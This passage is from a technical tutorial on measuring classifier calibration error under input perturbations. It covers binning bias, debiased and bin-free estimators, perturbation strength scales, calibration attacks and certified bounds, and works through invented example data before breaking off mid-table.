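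The direction of the bias and the advantage of equal-count bins are more certain than the exact percentages, for two reasons. First, Roelofs and colleagues squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight, so their percentages do not carry over exactly to the ECE formula above. Second, the fitted curves reproduced the real classifiers only roughly. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the measured error was 6.7% on the real outputs and averaged 8.4% on the simulated ones.

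### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Binning can also make the ECE too low, because the gaps of overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin partly or wholly cancel.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error cannot exceed the true error. The proof uses the same kind of averaging as the inequality for the overall gap. For any choice of bins and any model whose output varies continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, they also construct a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. That distribution is artificial, but it shows that no fixed set of bins can guarantee a correct answer.

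To look for the effect in practice, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 64.3% and measured its error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the estimated error was about 0.02. Finer bins gave higher estimates, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate. Such a rise needs checking against noise, because narrower bins also increase the upward bias of an uncorrected estimate.

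In the invented clean data, merging the four bins into two, with a boundary at 0.6, lowers the ECE from 0.0405 to 0.0365 because the underconfident lowest bin partly cancels the overconfident one beside it. A single bin gives the overall gap, 0.0345. Splitting existing bins never lowers the ECE but can raise it, whether the split reveals real miscalibration or only noise. With one prediction per bin, a perfectly calibrated model with every confidence at 0.8 would have an expected ECE of 0.32.

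The true error can therefore be higher or lower than the measured one. For each sample size, Roelofs and colleagues found a number of bins at which the two effects roughly balanced, and that number grew with the sample size. It also depended on the distribution of confidences and on the unknown accuracy curve, so a tester cannot look it up.

### Estimators with less bias

The easiest improvement is to use equal-count bins, which require no significant extra computation. In a perturbation test, however, their boundaries change with perturbation strength, a disadvantage discussed earlier. A tester can use fixed boundaries for the reliability diagrams and equal-count bins for the ECE, provided the report states which bins each uses.

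*Debiased estimators* subtract the expected contribution of noise. This is simplest for squared gaps, because noise with variance σ² raises the expected squared gap by exactly σ². Meteorologists developed the correction, and Kumar and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

The square root of the result is on the same scale as the ECE. On the clean invented data, the correction lowers the root-mean-square gap from 0.041 to 0.030. On the perturbed data it makes little difference, lowering the gap from 0.253 to 0.251. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions needed for a given relative accuracy grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins with it. The drawbacks are that the estimate can be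 negative and that squaring changes the quantity being measured.

For absolute gaps, the correction has to use the folding formula, in which the bias depends on the unknown true gap. Sadatsafavi and colleagues compare two solutions. The plug-in method treats the measured gaps as the true ones, calculates how much folding would inflate them, and subtracts that amount. The inversion method solves for true gaps that would produce the measured ones on average. Its global form shrinks all the gaps by one common factor. On the bins of the clean invented data, both methods lower the ECE from 0.0405 to just under 0.037, and neither changes the ECE of the perturbed data.

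In their simulations with perfectly calibrated models, global inversion removed between 52% and 66% of the bias, depending on how they smoothed the curve. For miscalibrated models, it cut the average bias by 72% with one common smoother but reduced the typical error of a single estimate by only 2%. With another smoother, it increased that error by 10%. A tester with one test set gets only one estimate, so the correction is most worthwhile when the measured error is close to the noise floor.

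Roelofs and colleagues proposed *monotonic-sweep binning*, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time while accuracy never falls from one bin to the next, then keeps the last number that met this condition. Across the simulations based on real networks, its average absolute bias was 0.347, apparently in percentage points, compared with 0.504 for the debiased estimator with equal-count bins. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. Like isotonic regression, sweep binning assumes that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises, which strong perturbation can make false. If the more confident half of the predictions is less accurate than the other half, the sweep stops at a single bin and returns only the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. It would then understate the error in a case that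 a tester particularly wants to catch.

A more recent method, from *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), does not need bins. It estimates the direction of the miscalibration on one part of the test set and its size on another. The procedure for a classifier's confidence in its chosen class is as follows.

1. Divide the test set into five parts. On four of them, fit a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence.
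2. Give each prediction in the fifth part a sign s_i. It is +1 if the curve lies below the prediction's confidence, which suggests overconfidence, and −1 if the curve lies above it.
3. Average s_i(p̂_i − c_i) over the fifth part, where p̂_i is the confidence and c_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the five results.

If all the signs are right, the estimate equals the true calibration error on average. A wrong sign lowers that average, so it cannot be too high. Noise does not bias the estimate upward as it does the ECE, because the outcomes in the fifth part are not used to choose the signs. The curve can be inaccurate as long as it lies on the correct side of the confidence. Where the correct side is hard to determine, the gap is usually small, so a wrong sign lowers the estimate only slightly.

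Berta and colleagues tested the method on the predictions of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. Most of the estimators that were fitted and evaluated on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the two-class trials. The versions of V-ECE overestimated it in only 13% to 34% and typically underestimated it instead. The default version recovered a median of 84% of the true absolute error for two classes, and 72% for the full set of probabilities in multiclass problems.

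Ordinary binning did better in this benchmark than its reputation suggests. For the absolute error in two-class problems, 15 equal-count bins were about as accurate as the default V-ECE, and the difference was not statistically significant. Estimators fitted and evaluated on the same data also ranked the eight classifiers trained on each two-class data set better. Many of these classifiers were nearly calibrated and none classified images, so the result may not hold for perturbed photographs. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple setting, so a tester has to choose between methods that err in different directions.

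### Measures that answer other questions

The *maximum calibration error* replaces the ECE's weighted average of the gaps with the largest gap in any bin. It suits applications where one badly calibrated range of confidence could do serious harm, but the largest gap often occurs in the bin with the least data. On the clean invented inputs, the maximum is 0.06 and comes from the lowest bin, whose 50 predictions are consistent with perfect calibration.

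*Classwise error* covers the predicted probabilities of all the classes. The usual ECE, also called top-label ECE, covers only the probability of the class the system chooses. For each class, the tester compares the predicted probability with how often that class is correct, then averages over the classes. Kumar and colleagues, who call this marginal calibration error, give the example of a system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, where the doctor needs both probabilities to be reliable. The ranking of methods can depend on which error is measured. In work that Kumar and colleagues cite, temperature scaling had a lower top-label error than vector scaling but did worse on a per-class measure.

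Classwise values can be small even when calibration is poor. The predicted probabilities and the true frequencies each add up to 1 over the classes, so the absolute gaps add up to at most 2, and their average over 1,000 classes is at most 0.002. The abbreviation MCE can also be confusing, because Kumar and colleagues use it for marginal calibration error and many other papers use it for maximum calibration error.

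*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) addresses the sudden jumps in binned ECE that tiny changes in confidence can cause. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with confidence exactly 0.8 and gets 800 right, so its ECE is zero. If the confidence of the correct answers rises to 0.801 and that of the wrong ones falls to 0.799, a bin boundary at 0.8 separates the two groups and the ECE jumps to 0.32. The paper's method first smooths the observations with a kernel, a weighted average in which nearby confidences count most, and then computes the calibration error of the smoothed curve. Tiny changes in confidence then have little effect on the error, and the same curve serves as the reliability diagram. The accompanying Python package, relplot, sets the amount of smoothing automatically.

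Such jumps may be rare in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) derives where they occur and proposes its own smoothed measure. In its initial experiments on trained image classifiers, the binned ECE stayed close to the smoothed version. Smoothing also has drawbacks. Researchers may override the automatic width, and they then have to report the width they chose, just as they would a bin count. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes it at 0.05 for its diagrams. Large test sets can also require too much memory to plot. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) used a subsample of 5,000 predictions for its smooth ECE plots for this reason.

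The *KL-based calibration error* replaces the absolute gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, chose it for a study of classifiers on partly altered inputs because it matches the cross-entropy loss, another name for the negative log-likelihood used in training. Their definition covers the whole set of class probabilities. If we look only at whether the chosen class was correct, the contribution of a bin with accuracy a and mean confidence p is

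$$a \ln\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

This measure penalizes overconfidence more heavily when confidence is near 1. The 4-point gap in the clean top bin, with confidence 0.96 and accuracy 0.92, contributes 0.016 before weighting. The same gap with confidence 0.54 and accuracy 0.50 would contribute only 0.003. However, the result has no simple interpretation in percentage points, and it becomes infinite if the model is wrong at a confidence of exactly 1. It may also be harder to estimate because, according to Berta and colleagues' analysis, this kind of error requires a curve that gives the right accuracy as well as showing correctly whether accuracy is above or below confidence.

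The cumulative-difference plot gives a measure that needs no bins or smoothing width. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues take the range of the graph, its highest point minus its lowest, which equals the largest total miscalibration over any stretch of confidences. The table compares the results for the invented data. The cumulative values in it were computed only at the bin boundaries, so the value for the clean data could be higher if the graph has peaks or dips between them.

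| Measure | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gap | 0.0345 | 0.2425 |
| ECE | 0.0405 | 0.2425 |
| Root-mean-square gap, debiased | 0.030 | 0.251 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| KL-based error, chosen class | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Range of the cumulative plot | 0.0375 | 0.2425 |

All six measures are worse on the perturbed inputs than on the clean ones, but by different factors. The ECE is 6 times its clean value, the maximum error about 5 times and the KL-based error about 15 times. A relative increase in calibration error is therefore hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

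### The margin of error

How to compute an interval depends on how close the ECE is to the noise floor. Every gap is clearly positive in the perturbed invented data, so the ECE behaves like an ordinary average. Its standard error is about 0.015, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.27.

For a small ECE, many researchers use the bootstrap. They draw N predictions at random from the test set, with replacement, and recompute the ECE. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. However, each resample adds new noise to gaps that already contain some. On the clean invented data, the resampled values would average about 0.044, higher than the measured ECE of 0.0405, which itself tends to be too high. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that such an interval never contains zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. They suggest correcting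 for bias in each resample, but leave it to later studies to establish how often the resulting interval contains the true value.

In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) derive an interval for the squared version of the measure. The debiased estimate varies differently when the model is calibrated than when it is not, so a single standard formula fails. Their interval accounts for both cases and can include zero. In their simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error was small. If the interval includes zero, the data do not distinguish the model from a calibrated one. With a small test set, this is only weak evidence of calibration, because even substantial miscalibration can go undetected.

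A tester who only wants to know whether the ECE exceeds what sampling noise would produce can reuse the simulation behind consistency bars and compute the ECE of each simulated data set. For the clean invented data, about 95% of the simulated values would fall below 0.026. The measured ECE of 0.0405 is well above that, so the mild overconfidence is unlikely to be due to noise. A thousand predictions are enough to detect it here because most of the confidences are close to 1, where accuracy varies less from sample to sample than near 0.5.

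### What to report

Readers need to know the number of bins and how the researchers formed them. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 equal-width bins as the usual choice, but *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses 10 by default. With equal-count bins, going from 10 to 15 raises the noise floor by about 22%. The sample size matters just as much. With 15 bins and confidences near 0.8, an ECE of 0.03 is within the range of noise for 1,000 predictions but is strong evidence of miscalibration for 10,000. Readers also need to know whether the error is top-label or classwise, whether it averages absolute or squared gaps, whether it includes a bias correction, and how the researchers computed any interval.

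For the clean invented data, it would be enough to write: "The top-label ECE is 0.041, computed from absolute gaps in four equal-width bins between 0.2 and 1.0, with 1,000 predictions and no bias correction. In 95% of simulations of a calibrated model, the ECE was less than 0.026."

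## Choosing the perturbation and the scale of its strength

The horizontal axis of an ECE curve depends on which perturbation the tester applies and the units used to measure its strength. These choices can make the same classifier's curve flat or steep, so the tester should make them before looking at any calibration results.

### The main families

ImageNet-C is the standard ready-made set of corrupted images for testing image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Each level is only a label for a setting chosen in advance, such as the width of a blur.

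Other perturbations have a natural unit. Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by increasing angles and, in a separate test, shifted them sideways. They also used an advertising data set of 37 million examples, in which many features are categorical (each value is a label from a list). Each categorical value had a fixed probability of being replaced with a random new one, and this probability served as the strength of the perturbation. The replacement roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time.

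For text, the strength can be the number of typing errors per 100 characters or the share of words replaced by synonyms. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that fits any kind of input. Given a distance d between inputs, the perturbations of x allowed at strength ε are

$$\Delta_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\}$$

Adversarial perturbations, which an algorithm designs to make a particular model fail, use the same kind of limit. For images, ε usually limits either the change to any single colour value or the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. These scales are not interchangeable, because the conversion between them depends on the size of the image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 gives a length of about 0.43 on a CIFAR-10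 image of 32 by 32 pixels, but about 3.0 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Family | Strength setting | How the correct answer can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Common corruptions | Level 1 to 5, or the setting behind it | The object is no longer visible |
| Rotation | Degrees | A 6 turns into a 9 |
| Feature masking | Share of features hidden | The mask covers the only informative feature |
| Categorical replacement | Probability of replacing each value | The new value makes another answer correct |
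| Text edits | Edits per 100 characters or words | An edit removes the word "not" |
| Adversarial change | Limit ε | The limit is large enough to redraw the object |

### When the correct answer does not survive

A perturbation can change an input's correct label. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits has confidence 0.9 on every image and is 90% accurate, so it is perfectly calibrated. A strong rotation turns 20% of the test images into readable images of a different digit, and the classifier still reads 90% of both the changed and the unchanged images correctly. If the tester scores it against the old labels, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, plus at most 2 points from misreadings that happen to match the old label. Its confidence then appears to exceed its accuracy by 16 to 18 points, although it is still calibrated on what the images now show. Invalid labels therefore tend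 to look like overconfidence, and the effect usually grows with the strength of the perturbation, as real overconfidence might.

A perturbation can also remove the evidence for the correct answer without changing the answer. A photograph of a dog covered in heavy noise is still a photograph of a dog, but perhaps nobody could tell. Calibration error is still meaningful here, because a calibrated classifier would lower its confidence to the accuracy it can still achieve by guessing, so a confidence of 0.9 would be real overconfidence. However, the result describes the classifier's behaviour on unreadable inputs, and averaging it with results at milder strengths would hide the difference. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for adjusting a network's internal representations of images, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object.

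Some perturbations require changing the label as well as the input. In crowd counting, for example, the label includes the position of every head in the picture. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark of 23 corruptions for this task, marks those that require transforming the head positions too.

A tester can tell these cases apart by showing people a random sample of the most strongly perturbed inputs, without the originals, and asking them to choose a class or answer "cannot tell". If they choose the original label, the classifier's errors on those inputs are real errors. If they agree on a different label, the tester has to relabel the inputs or reduce the strength. If most of them cannot tell, the main part of the axis should end at a lower strength. A hundred inputs are enough for a rough check. If 95 answers match the original labels, the 95% interval for the true share of matches is about 91%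 to 99%. The sample should also include some clean inputs, because people disagree with some of the original labels even without perturbation.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, with 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Shen and colleagues used an existing image-quality formula to measure strength as the share of visual information lost, from 0 for the original to 1 for complete loss. As strength increased, human accuracy fell slowly until a turning point, then much faster. The turning point differed between dissimilar corruptions, and it is a reasonable place to end the main part of the axis.

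But evidence for the label may remain even when people fail to identify it. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than the participants once the loss exceeded 0.85. The participants saw each image only briefly, so a tester checking whether a label is still valid should let people look for as long as they like.

Image quality ratings are a poor substitute for this check. *DistortBench* (2026) reports that mean human ratings across 10,125 distorted images fell from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5. For 22 of the 25 distortion types, the mean rating never rose as the level increased. These ratings support the order of the levels, but they do not show that people could still name what was in the pictures.

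### Why level 3 of one family is not level 3 of another

A benchmark's levels rank the settings within one family of perturbations, but they are not calibrated across families. In *AegisBench* (2026), which tests systems that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, smoke haze and dust haze leave almost the same contrast at level 3 (0.0475 and 0.0489). But one detector found 39.1% of the people through one haze and 5.8% through the other. Matching the two families on contrast, a sensible physical measurement, did not make them equally hard.

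The severity levels within a family can also be unevenly spaced. In *CrowdCC*, blurring the distant part of the scene raised the average counting error by 18% at the lowest of three levels and by 182% at the highest, while the error under several other corruptions differed much less between levels. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured the distortion at each level of ImageNet-C-style corruptions with three standard image-quality metrics. The levels were not evenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured distortion barely followed the order of the levels.

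Five levels may also leave out much of the range. Shen and colleagues divided their scale of visual loss into 40 equal intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 ImageNet-C pictures. Coverage ran from 59% for brightness to 33% for motion blur and glass blur. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no pictures with a loss below 0.5, so even level 1 is strong by this measure. The range affected comparisons between models. One network was more accurate than another on the ImageNet-C noise pictures but less accurate on average over the full range.

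Averaging calibration error over perturbation families at each level combines perturbations that differ in severity. If level 3 of fog is severe and level 3 of brightness is mild, the level 3 average does not describe the calibration error under either one.

### Ways to make the scales comparable

The easiest improvement is to use *physical units*, such as degrees, the percentage of light remaining, or blur width as a share of image width. Users can compare these with the conditions in which the system will work. *AegisBench* defines lengths such as blur width per 1,000 pixels of the image's longer side, so that a level means the same on large and small images. Physical units still do not determine how many degrees of rotation equal a given amount of blur, and they do not make a simulated effect realistic. *AegisBench* does not claim that its levels correspond to any particular incident.

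*A shared measure of image damage*, such as the one Shen and colleagues used, puts several families of perturbation on one axis. It also evens out differences between pictures, since the same brightening can make an object easier to see in a dark photograph and hide it in a bright one. But the measure applies only to changes in pixel values, so it excludes rotation. Perturbations that do equal damage by one formula can also affect a network very differently, as the two hazes show.

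*Matching on accuracy loss* measures a perturbation's strength by how much it lowers the accuracy of a reference classifier. The tester chooses a target accuracy and finds the setting of each perturbation that brings the classifier down to it. *RDumb* (2023) describes a benchmark built this way, with reference accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2%. The benchmark blends pairs of corruptions and adjusts their severities in steps of 0.25 to stay near the target. *RDumb++* (2026) uses the 17% version to test methods that adapt a network while it runs. These targets are too low for most ECE curves, which also need milder perturbations, such as ones that lower accuracy by 5, 10 and 20 points.

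Perturbations matched on a reference classifier's accuracy may reduce another network's accuracy by different amounts. The tester could instead match on each tested classifier's own accuracy, which suits the question of whether confidence has changed in line with accuracy. But two classifiers would then be tested on different images, and the graph would no longer show that one of them can take twice as much blur as the other for the same loss of accuracy.

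Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for differences in difficulty between corruptions after measuring the error rates. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network. The same division would be risky for calibration error. If the reference network had an ECE of 0.01 at some level, mostly from estimation noise, a tested network with an ECE of 0.02 would be rated twice as bad at that level.

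The safest default is to plot a separate curve for each perturbation family, with its own axis in physical units. This does not require assuming that strengths are equivalent across families, and it shows which perturbation worsens calibration, though it produces more graphs. A tester who needs one summary can add an accuracy-matched comparison that names the reference classifier, but should keep the separate curves.

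### Spacing, random draws and inputs

The grid of strengths should include zero and extend to where people begin to fail at the task, or to where accuracy approaches guessing. Equal steps are sensible for rotation, but some perturbations need another scale. Shen and colleagues sampled settings evenly for two types of noise and got few mildly affected pictures, because the amount of noise grew exponentially with the setting. Steps that are equal in measured damage would work better for such noise.

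A short pilot run can show where to add points. If accuracy at five settings is 90%, 88%, 60%, 55% and 53%, most of the loss happens between the second and third, so extra points belong there. The tester should choose them using the accuracy results and fix the grid before computing any ECE, because adjusting it afterwards could favour a particular conclusion.

The clean inputs should go through the same processing as the perturbed ones. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy picture also has some compression damage. If the pictures at strength zero skip that step, the first interval of the curve shows the combined effect of noise and compression.

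Many perturbations are random, and a second draw of noise gives slightly different predictions. Repeating the draws helps, but not as much as adding inputs. Suppose input i is classified correctly with probability qᵢ over the random draws. With N inputs and R draws for each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(q_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } q_i(1-q_i)}{R}\right)$$

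Only the second term shrinks with more draws. For example, with 1,000 inputs, half with qᵢ = 0.9 and half with qᵢ = 0.3, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with one draw per input and 1.1 with five, and more draws cannot bring it below 0.95. Treating the five draws per input as 5,000 independent predictions would give 0.7, which is too small. To avoid the same mistake in an interval for the ECE, the tester can pool the draws in the bins but resample whole inputs, keeping each input's draws together.

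The draws should also be reproducible. *AegisBench* seeds its random number generator from the image, the corruption, the level and one global number, so anyone can recreate the same test set. This gives each level a new random pattern. A tester can instead use one pattern per image and scale it up, which removes some of the noise from differences between strengths but makes the whole curve depend on the same patterns.

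*A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) treats the clean picture, the type of corruption and its severity as the causes of a corrupted picture. Using the same inputs at every strength holds the clean picture constant and makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 inputs falls from 80% to 75%, with 70 answers becoming wrong and 20 becoming right. The standard error of the 5-point fall is 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 points if each strength had its own sample of 1,000 inputs.

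If an input becomes unreadable at one strength, the tester should either remove it at every strength or end the scale below that point. Removing it only where it is unreadable would leave an easier set of inputs at the strongest settings, and accuracy could appear to recover.

### Average case and worst case

Tests with random noise, blur and typing errors estimate how a model behaves on average under typical perturbations of a given strength. An adversarial test looks for the most damaging change allowed by the limit ε, which may almost never occur by chance. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average accuracy over a set of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy over all small changes.

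The average case suits a camera that will be used in fog, but the worst case is more suitable for a system that someone may want to deceive. Average-case and worst-case curves should not share an axis, even when both use the same ε. An attack gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, because a better attack might find a more harmful change. An upper bound requires a mathematical guarantee.

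### Inputs that are easy to attack

Sensitivity to attack is related to calibration even on clean inputs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7% respectively. For each test image, they estimated the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. They sorted the images by the size of this change into ten equal groups and computed each group's accuracy, mean confidence and ECE on the unaltered images.

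Mean confidence exceeded accuracy in every group on all three data sets. The ECE was generally highest for the images that were easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its easiest-to-attack group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set and less overfitting may be responsible, but they did not test this.

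Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a group with 99% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 1 percentage point, while a group with 60% accuracy can be overconfident by up to 40. The result is still useful because it shows that most of the miscalibration occurs on inputs near the boundary between two classes. Qin and colleagues used it to design a training method that gives softer target probabilities to fragile examples. The method reduced the average ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 16.7% to 6.4%.

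### Changing the confidence but not the answer

An attack can also target calibration directly by altering the input to change the model's confidence but not its predicted class. Accuracy is then unchanged, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tried four versions of such an attack. With a limit of 2/255, the most harmful one raised the ECE of a 50-layer ImageNet network from 3.70% to 47.23%, measured with equal-count bins. Another lowered it to 1.06%, so an attacker could also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, reduced the increase. The ECE of a network trained this way rose from 9.03% to at most 13.54% with the same limit.

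Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attack*, compared attacks that raise confidence, lower it, randomize it, or do the most harm to calibration by lowering it on correct answers and raising it on wrong ones. For a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-100 with 88.1% accuracy, the last kind increased the calibration error from 0.052 to 0.606 and reduced mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.502. The overall gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is therefore −0.379, and by the relation between the ECE and the overall gap, the overconfident bins contributed about 0.11 to the error. They could have contributed at most 0.119, if every wrong answer had full confidence, so the attack came close to the maximum possible effect on wrong answers.

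An attack that only raised confidence did much less harm, since an accurate model has little room to be overconfident. On Caltech-101, where the network was 96.6% accurate but had a mean confidence of 93.6%, this attack reduced the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.028.

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss without explicitly requiring calibration under perturbation. Good results against attacks on accuracy therefore don't replace measuring the ECE under attack.

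### Certified upper bounds

Emde and colleagues also looked for upper limits that hold whatever the attacker does. They define the certified calibration error at radius R as the largest ECE that anyone could produce by changing every input x_n by an amount δ_n of length at most R:

$$\text{CCE}(R) = \max_{\|\delta_n\|_2 \le R \text{ for all } n} \text{ECE}(x_1 + \delta_1, \dots, x_N + \delta_N)$$

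They start from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input (100,000 in their experiments) and combines the results. The combined prediction changes slowly as the input changes, so they can guarantee, with high probability, that the class stays the same within some radius of the input and that the confidence stays within a known range.

These ranges give an upper bound on the Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The score is highest when each correct answer has the lowest confidence in its range and each wrong answer has the highest. The ECE is harder to bound because gaps can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin holds five correct and five wrong answers, and each confidence can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. The Brier score is highest with the correct answers at 0.45 and the wrong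 ones at 0.55, but the gap is then zero. Putting all ten at 0.55 gives a gap of 0.05. Emde and colleagues therefore use a numerical solver to search over confidences and bin assignments together.

The CIFAR-10 comparison uses the best-calibrated networks among those whose certified accuracy (the share of predictions guaranteed to stay correct) is within 3 points of the highest. The last column of the table covers networks trained further on attacks designed to maximize the calibration error.

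| Radius | Certified accuracy | Bound on ECE, ordinary adversarial training | Bound on ECE, calibration-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Even small radii permit a large calibration error, and the special training helps mainly at larger ones. On ImageNet it made a difference of only 1% to 2%. Emde and colleagues state that their bounds on the ECE are approximate, since the solver may miss the true maximum. They certify calibration at a given radius only for predictions whose class they can guarantee at that radius, so the rows may describe different groups of inputs.

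A more recent method avoids smoothing and works on any trained network whose gradients are available. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the calibration gap in each bin separately, for inputs whose confidence is far enough from the bin's edges. The bound for bin k is

$$|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k| + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2 m_k}} + L_k R$$

The first term is the gap on clean data. The second allows for sampling error with m_k inputs, and is 0.14 for 100 inputs when α = 0.05. The third is the radius R times L_k, the highest rate at which confidence changes for any input in the bin.

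Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image data sets at radius 0.1, using random noise and four kinds of attack. On the eight data sets whose test images resembled the training images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers, compared with less than half for the simpler alternatives. It held less often on the other three, and with an 18-layer ResNet it held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

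The bounds fail in up to 10% of bins, so they are not a strict guarantee. One reason is that the method estimates L_k from the slope at the original input, and the slope may be steeper nearby. Another is that the second term covers only sampling error, but an attack can also lower the accuracy itself by changing the predicted classes. The bounds are also loose, and for the two smaller transformers they differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step.

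## Plotting calibration error against strength and finding where confidence leaves accuracy

After choosing a perturbation and a grid of strengths, the tester runs one unchanged model on the same test inputs at every strength. The graph should include accuracy and confidence as well as ECE, because ECE alone cannot show whether accuracy fell, confidence rose or both changed.

1. Fix everything except the strength: the model's weights, the image processing, any temperature, the test inputs, their labels and the bins for the ECE. Turn off any feature that lets the model adapt to its inputs during the test, since the tester would otherwise be measuring a different model at each strength. Write down the rule for the point of departure, which is explained below.
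2. At each strength s, perturb all N inputs and run the model. For input i, record the confidence p̂ᵢ(s) and the outcome cᵢ(s), which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. At each strength, compute the ECE and the three averages

$$\text{acc}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i(s) \qquad \text{conf}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \hat{p}_i(s) \qquad \text{gap}(s) = \text{conf}(s) - \text{acc}(s)$$

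4. Draw N inputs at random, with replacement. Take the recorded results for these inputs at every strength and recompute all the quantities in step 3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Plot accuracy and mean confidence against strength on one pair of axes, and the ECE on another pair below. At each strength, add an interval that covers the middle 95% of the resampled values.

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) plots accuracy and confidence against corruption strength for three models that answer questions about photographs. The vertical distance between the two lines is the overall gap, so a reader can see whether a model is overconfident and which line moves as the corruption gets stronger.

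Step 4 uses the same draw at every strength so that the intervals keep the precision gained by reusing the same inputs. On the clean invented inputs, the overall gap has a standard error of about 0.011, and at a moderate strength it might be 0.013. If the tester resampled each strength separately, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps would appear to be 0.017. If the errors (confidence minus outcome) on the clean and perturbed versions of an input have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.012.

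The caption should explain the intervals, because published graphs use similar marks for different kinds of variation. Ovadia and colleagues shade the standard error over 10 training runs in their test on handwritten digits, which shows how much the result depends on the training run. For photographs, they draw box plots to show how much the result depends on the type of corruption, with each box covering the middle half of the results for 16 types. Neither method shows how much the result would change with another sample of test inputs.

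### An invented sweep

The next table extends the invented data set from earlier sections to six perturbation strengths. Strength 0 is the clean data and strength 5 is the strong perturbation, both with the same values as before.

| Strength | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overall gap | Rise in gap since strength 0 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.813 | 0.8475 | 0.0345 | – | 0.0405 |
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.8300 | 0.0400 | 0.0055 | 0.0450 |
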